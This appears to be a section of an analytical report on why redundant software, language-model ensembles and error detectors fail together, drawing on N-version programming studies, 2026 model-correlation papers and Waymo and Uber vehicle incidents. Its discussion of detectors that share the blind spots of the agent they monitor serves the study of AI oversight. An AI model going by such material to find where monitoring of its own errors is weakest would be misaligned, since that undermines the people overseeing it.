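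The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

### Why separate systems fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(*x*) now be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. If we pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

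$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. It plays a similar role to the shared part of an ensemble's error.

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. On average, a randomly chosen program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two randomly chosen programs both fail on 1% × ½ × ½, or 0.25%. If failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, so joint failures are 100 times as common as independence would imply. When one program fails, the other also fails 50% of the time.

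A low failure rate does not make failures independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, the average program fails on only one input in 5,000, and only 10% of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. A majority vote among five programs reduces failures by a factor of about 100, while the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

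A detector has a different job from a second program. If *s*(*x*) is the chance that it stays silent on *x*, and θ(*x*) is now the chance that the agent errs, the rate of undetected errors is

$$E[\theta s] = E[\theta]\,E[s] + \text{Cov}(\theta, s)$$

A detector that rarely raises an alarm helps little if its alarms are independent of the agent's errors. If the agent errs on half of the hardest 1% of inputs, and the detector raises an alarm on a random 1% of all inputs, 0.495% of inputs cause undetected errors, compared with 0.5% without a detector. If all the alarms fall on the hardest 1% instead, no errors go undetected. The detector has to raise alarms more often where the agent is more likely to fail, and it can't learn to do this if the hard inputs look ordinary in its training data.

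Testing can make the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Suppose two programs each have nine faults of their own and one in common, and each fault causes failures on a different 0.01% of inputs. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and when one fails, the other gets the right answer nine times out of ten. If testing removes only the faults that the programs don't share, each program fails a tenth as often, but every remaining failure is a joint one.

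The same could happen to an agent and a detector that developers debug in the same simulator. Testing removes the errors that the simulator can reproduce, so those that remain are more likely to involve something missing from the simulator, which neither system could have learned there.

### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with programs written by AI. They combined 23 models, run in five coding tools, with three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

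Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, the circle that passes through them is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake occurred in all three languages and with most of the coding tools.

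Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program.

The remaining failures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing a fault that made them all fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three programs fails on those inputs if at least two have the fault. This is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios, which alone gives an average of 131 failures across all trios.

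If this explanation is right, an alarm triggered by any disagreement would have worked better than the vote. It could miss those inputs only if all three programs had the fault, as in 816 trios, or about 5%. This result is encouraging for disagreement detectors, but it depends on the 30 programs without the fault. If all 48 programs had come from a process that produced the same mistake, every trio would have agreed on the wrong answer.

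### Why pairwise correlations cannot predict joint failure

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen also fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model, to the correlations between the errors of each pair of models. The copula predicted that all the models would fail together on only 2.3% of problems.

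There were only 17 such failures, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the prediction. A simpler statistical model with a single typical correlation was accurate for two language models, but its error grew as Chen added more language models.

Better estimates of the correlations would not solve the problem, because correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. The table shows this with three models. In each row, the listed combinations of right and wrong answers are equally likely.

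| Possible combinations | Each model is wrong | Any given pair is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Only those with an even number of errors | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Only those with an odd number of errors | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Every pair of models has a correlation of zero in all three rows, but the rate of joint failure ranges from 0% to 25%. Chen proves that the same ambiguity exists for any larger number of models.

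Chen attributes the excess failures to a small set of problems that every model gets wrong. Suppose these make up 5% of problems, and each model independently gets 20% of the others wrong. Two models then both fail on 5% + 95% × 4%, or 8.8%, of problems. With 67 models the rate is 5%, and adding more models would not lower it. A faulty answer key or an overly strict automatic grader would also make every model fail a problem, so some of the 17 problems may not have been too hard.

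The format of the questions also matters, because multiple choice can hide a gap in knowledge that every model shares. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found no joint failures among 52 models on 130 questions. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the same questions, all 52 failed on 10 of them. If 52 models each guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million.

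### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, estimated how many independent voters 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are worth. The calculation splits their correlated errors into separate patterns. If λ<sub>*i*</sub> is the strength of pattern *i* (an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix), the effective number of voters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

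Seventeen models would count as 17 effective voters if their errors were uncorrelated, which would give 17 patterns of equal strength, and as one if their errors were identical, which would give a single pattern. On VQAv2, a standard set of image questions, one pattern accounted for 58% of the variation, and the models counted as 2.86 effective voters. Over three sets of questions, that number ranged from 2.5 to 3.6.

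Errors by models from the same family, such as several versions of Qwen, had an average correlation of 0.67. The average between different families was still 0.53. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. On another 1.1%, every model was wrong.

A disagreement detector fails when models choose the same wrong answer, which is a stricter condition than all of them being wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, measured this with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same one of the three wrong options. This average may be inflated, because a question that only one model missed would count as 100% agreement unless the calculation excluded it.

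A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the errors are correlated, but the vote did much better than the average model, and it fell short of the best model partly because weaker models also voted.

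There were only five questions that all 15 models missed, and at least two of those had flaws that could explain the shared failure. One depended on a document that the models did not receive, and another was ambiguous.

### From question answering to agents and detectors

These studies show that systems from competing developers can make the same errors even when nobody intended them to be similar. The members of an ensemble trained in one simulator have much more in common, so they may share more of their errors. However, the two settings are too different to apply the studies' percentages to such ensembles.

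Difficulty can also make errors correlated even within a single model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, repeatedly asked the same language models for rough estimates of quantities. About 87% of the squared error came from a bias that a model repeated each time it answered the same question, so averaging the answers reduced the typical error by only about 6%. This 87% is a share of squared error, while the 87% from the law questions is a share of models, so the two can't be compared.

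Different models can also have similar biases. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.41 to 0.83 between models' errors across four sets of estimation questions. Faulty answer keys explained little of this, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

Some patterns of joint failure come from the test itself. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. Without reordering the answer options, a researcher might have mistaken this preference for a shared gap in knowledge.

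Most of these measurements count wrong answers regardless of the models' confidence, so they combine known unknowns, which a confidence threshold could catch, with unknown unknowns. The joint failures Chen reports also include problems on which the 67 models gave different wrong answers, and a disagreement detector would have flagged those.

Question answering is also a better guide to detectors that use only the input than to those that check outcomes, because a language model answering exam questions never sees the results of its answers.

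### Two driverless cars and one towed pickup

A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle or its software in the US must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a clear case of identical software repeating an error. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

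Waymo wrote that its software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. This suggests that the cars had detected the pickup but misjudged its path, perhaps because vehicles so rarely face one way while moving another. Waymo entered "not reported" for both the cause of the defect and any warning that could occur, so there is no public evidence of whether the software's uncertainty rose.

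In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two copies of one program always fail on the same inputs, so their joint failure rate equals the failure rate of one copy. Real cars never receive identical inputs, but the two Waymo cars encountered the same pickup truck under very similar conditions. All 444 vehicles in the recall had the faulty software. The first car's experience did not help the second, and Waymo did not begin updating the fleet until nine days later.

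An outcome-checking detector might have helped before the first collision. If the pickup kept departing from its predicted path as the car approached, the prediction errors would have accumulated over many steps.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Sometimes the software contains signs of uncertainty but the system does not act on them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times, switching among vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

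Each change made the software discard the earlier record of Herzberg's movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in one-second delay, meant to prevent unnecessary emergency braking, held back its response. The human safety driver was not watching the road.

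The changing labels were evidence of uncertainty. A simple detector could have counted the changes and slowed the car when they repeated, without having to recognize a pedestrian with a bicycle. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash, so the same software could not repeat the error on the road.

### Buses, floodwater and closed freeways

Other failures began after the car had responded correctly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently registered a reason to stop, so the failure was probably in the decision to move on. In the same filing, Waymo mentions features that keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles. If one of these features made the cars move off, a rule meant to help vehicles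 such as ambulances would have caused the error with school buses.

The flood case followed a similar sequence. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of road it could not cross on 20 April 2026. NHTSA (2026) described the defect as software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Slowing down suggests that the software registered something unusual, but a car may also slow for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. If a warning signal caused the slowing, it was not strong enough to stop the car. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

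More than one Waymo car also drove into a freeway construction zone. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that cars had driven past signs closing the ramps. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) announced a recall of 3,871 vehicles that might enter such zones and keep driving. A press article, *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, reported that in some cases the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and in others it failed to recognise the closed zone.

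If the car fails to recognise a closed zone, a detector that uses the same representation may miss it too. If the car recognises the zone but gives priority to another hazard, an independent rule against entering closed lanes could use that information.

Waymo began sending out a software update for this defect on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a republished copy of the recall data. In November the company recalled its cars again. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and no final remedy, so the cars were staying off freeways. The second recall fits the earlier finding that fixing known failures can leave related ones in place, though it may have had a different cause and does not prove that the June update failed.

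California's regulator had barred Waymo from the state's freeways days earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the regulator cited three cars that entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another that tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. Its second recall covered junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, another situation where following the usual rules of the road is a mistake.

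### When cars do ask for help

The clearest case of a system detecting its own uncertainty occurred in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day.

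The developers had anticipated dark traffic lights and provided a way to ask for help, but they appear to have underestimated how many requests would come at the same time.

Cars running identical software make correlated requests for help as well as correlated errors, so a fleet with an excellent detector can still fail. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. If the requests are independent, about 10 cars need help at any moment, and a team that can handle 25 will almost always be large enough. But if a power cut makes 30% of the cars request help at once, the same team faces 300 requests.

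### What accident reports leave out

Recall notices do not show how often the software handled the same kind of situation without trouble. Waymo called the towed-pickup configuration "exceptionally rare" but gave no number. If its cars had hit two oddly towed vehicles, the failure rate would be 0.02% if they had met 10,000 and 50% if they had met four, but the filing would be the same. The count of 7,000 dark traffic lights is an exception, but the developers had anticipated that situation.

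The recall figures here include every vehicle that could make an error, not only those that did. All 444 vehicles in the pickup recall had the same software, but only two of them hit the pickup. The same applies to the recall of 3,871 vehicles.

The reports also over-represent failures with visible consequences. A car that hits something or enters a closed freeway attracts attention, but a car that delays an ambulance by 20 seconds may not appear in any record, and near misses are even less likely to appear. A detector would also need to catch these less visible errors.

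Some accidents may not involve a confident error. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child, who had minor injuries, had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. The software could not have seen the child in advance, but it could have allowed for the possibility of one appearing, because it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. We can't tell whether it did from a description of the collision, which doesn't include the probability the software assigned to a child appearing.

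Evaluating a detector requires its scores from ordinary drives as well as from accidents. Suppose a detector raised an alarm before 8 of 10 crashes. That result would be impressive if it raised alarms in only 1% of similar situations without a crash, but almost worthless if it raised them in 80%. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to record the detector's score and threshold every time a car met an unusual situation, whether or not it crashed. Someone would also have to identify those situations without relying on the detector, because otherwise the count would leave out the ones it missed.
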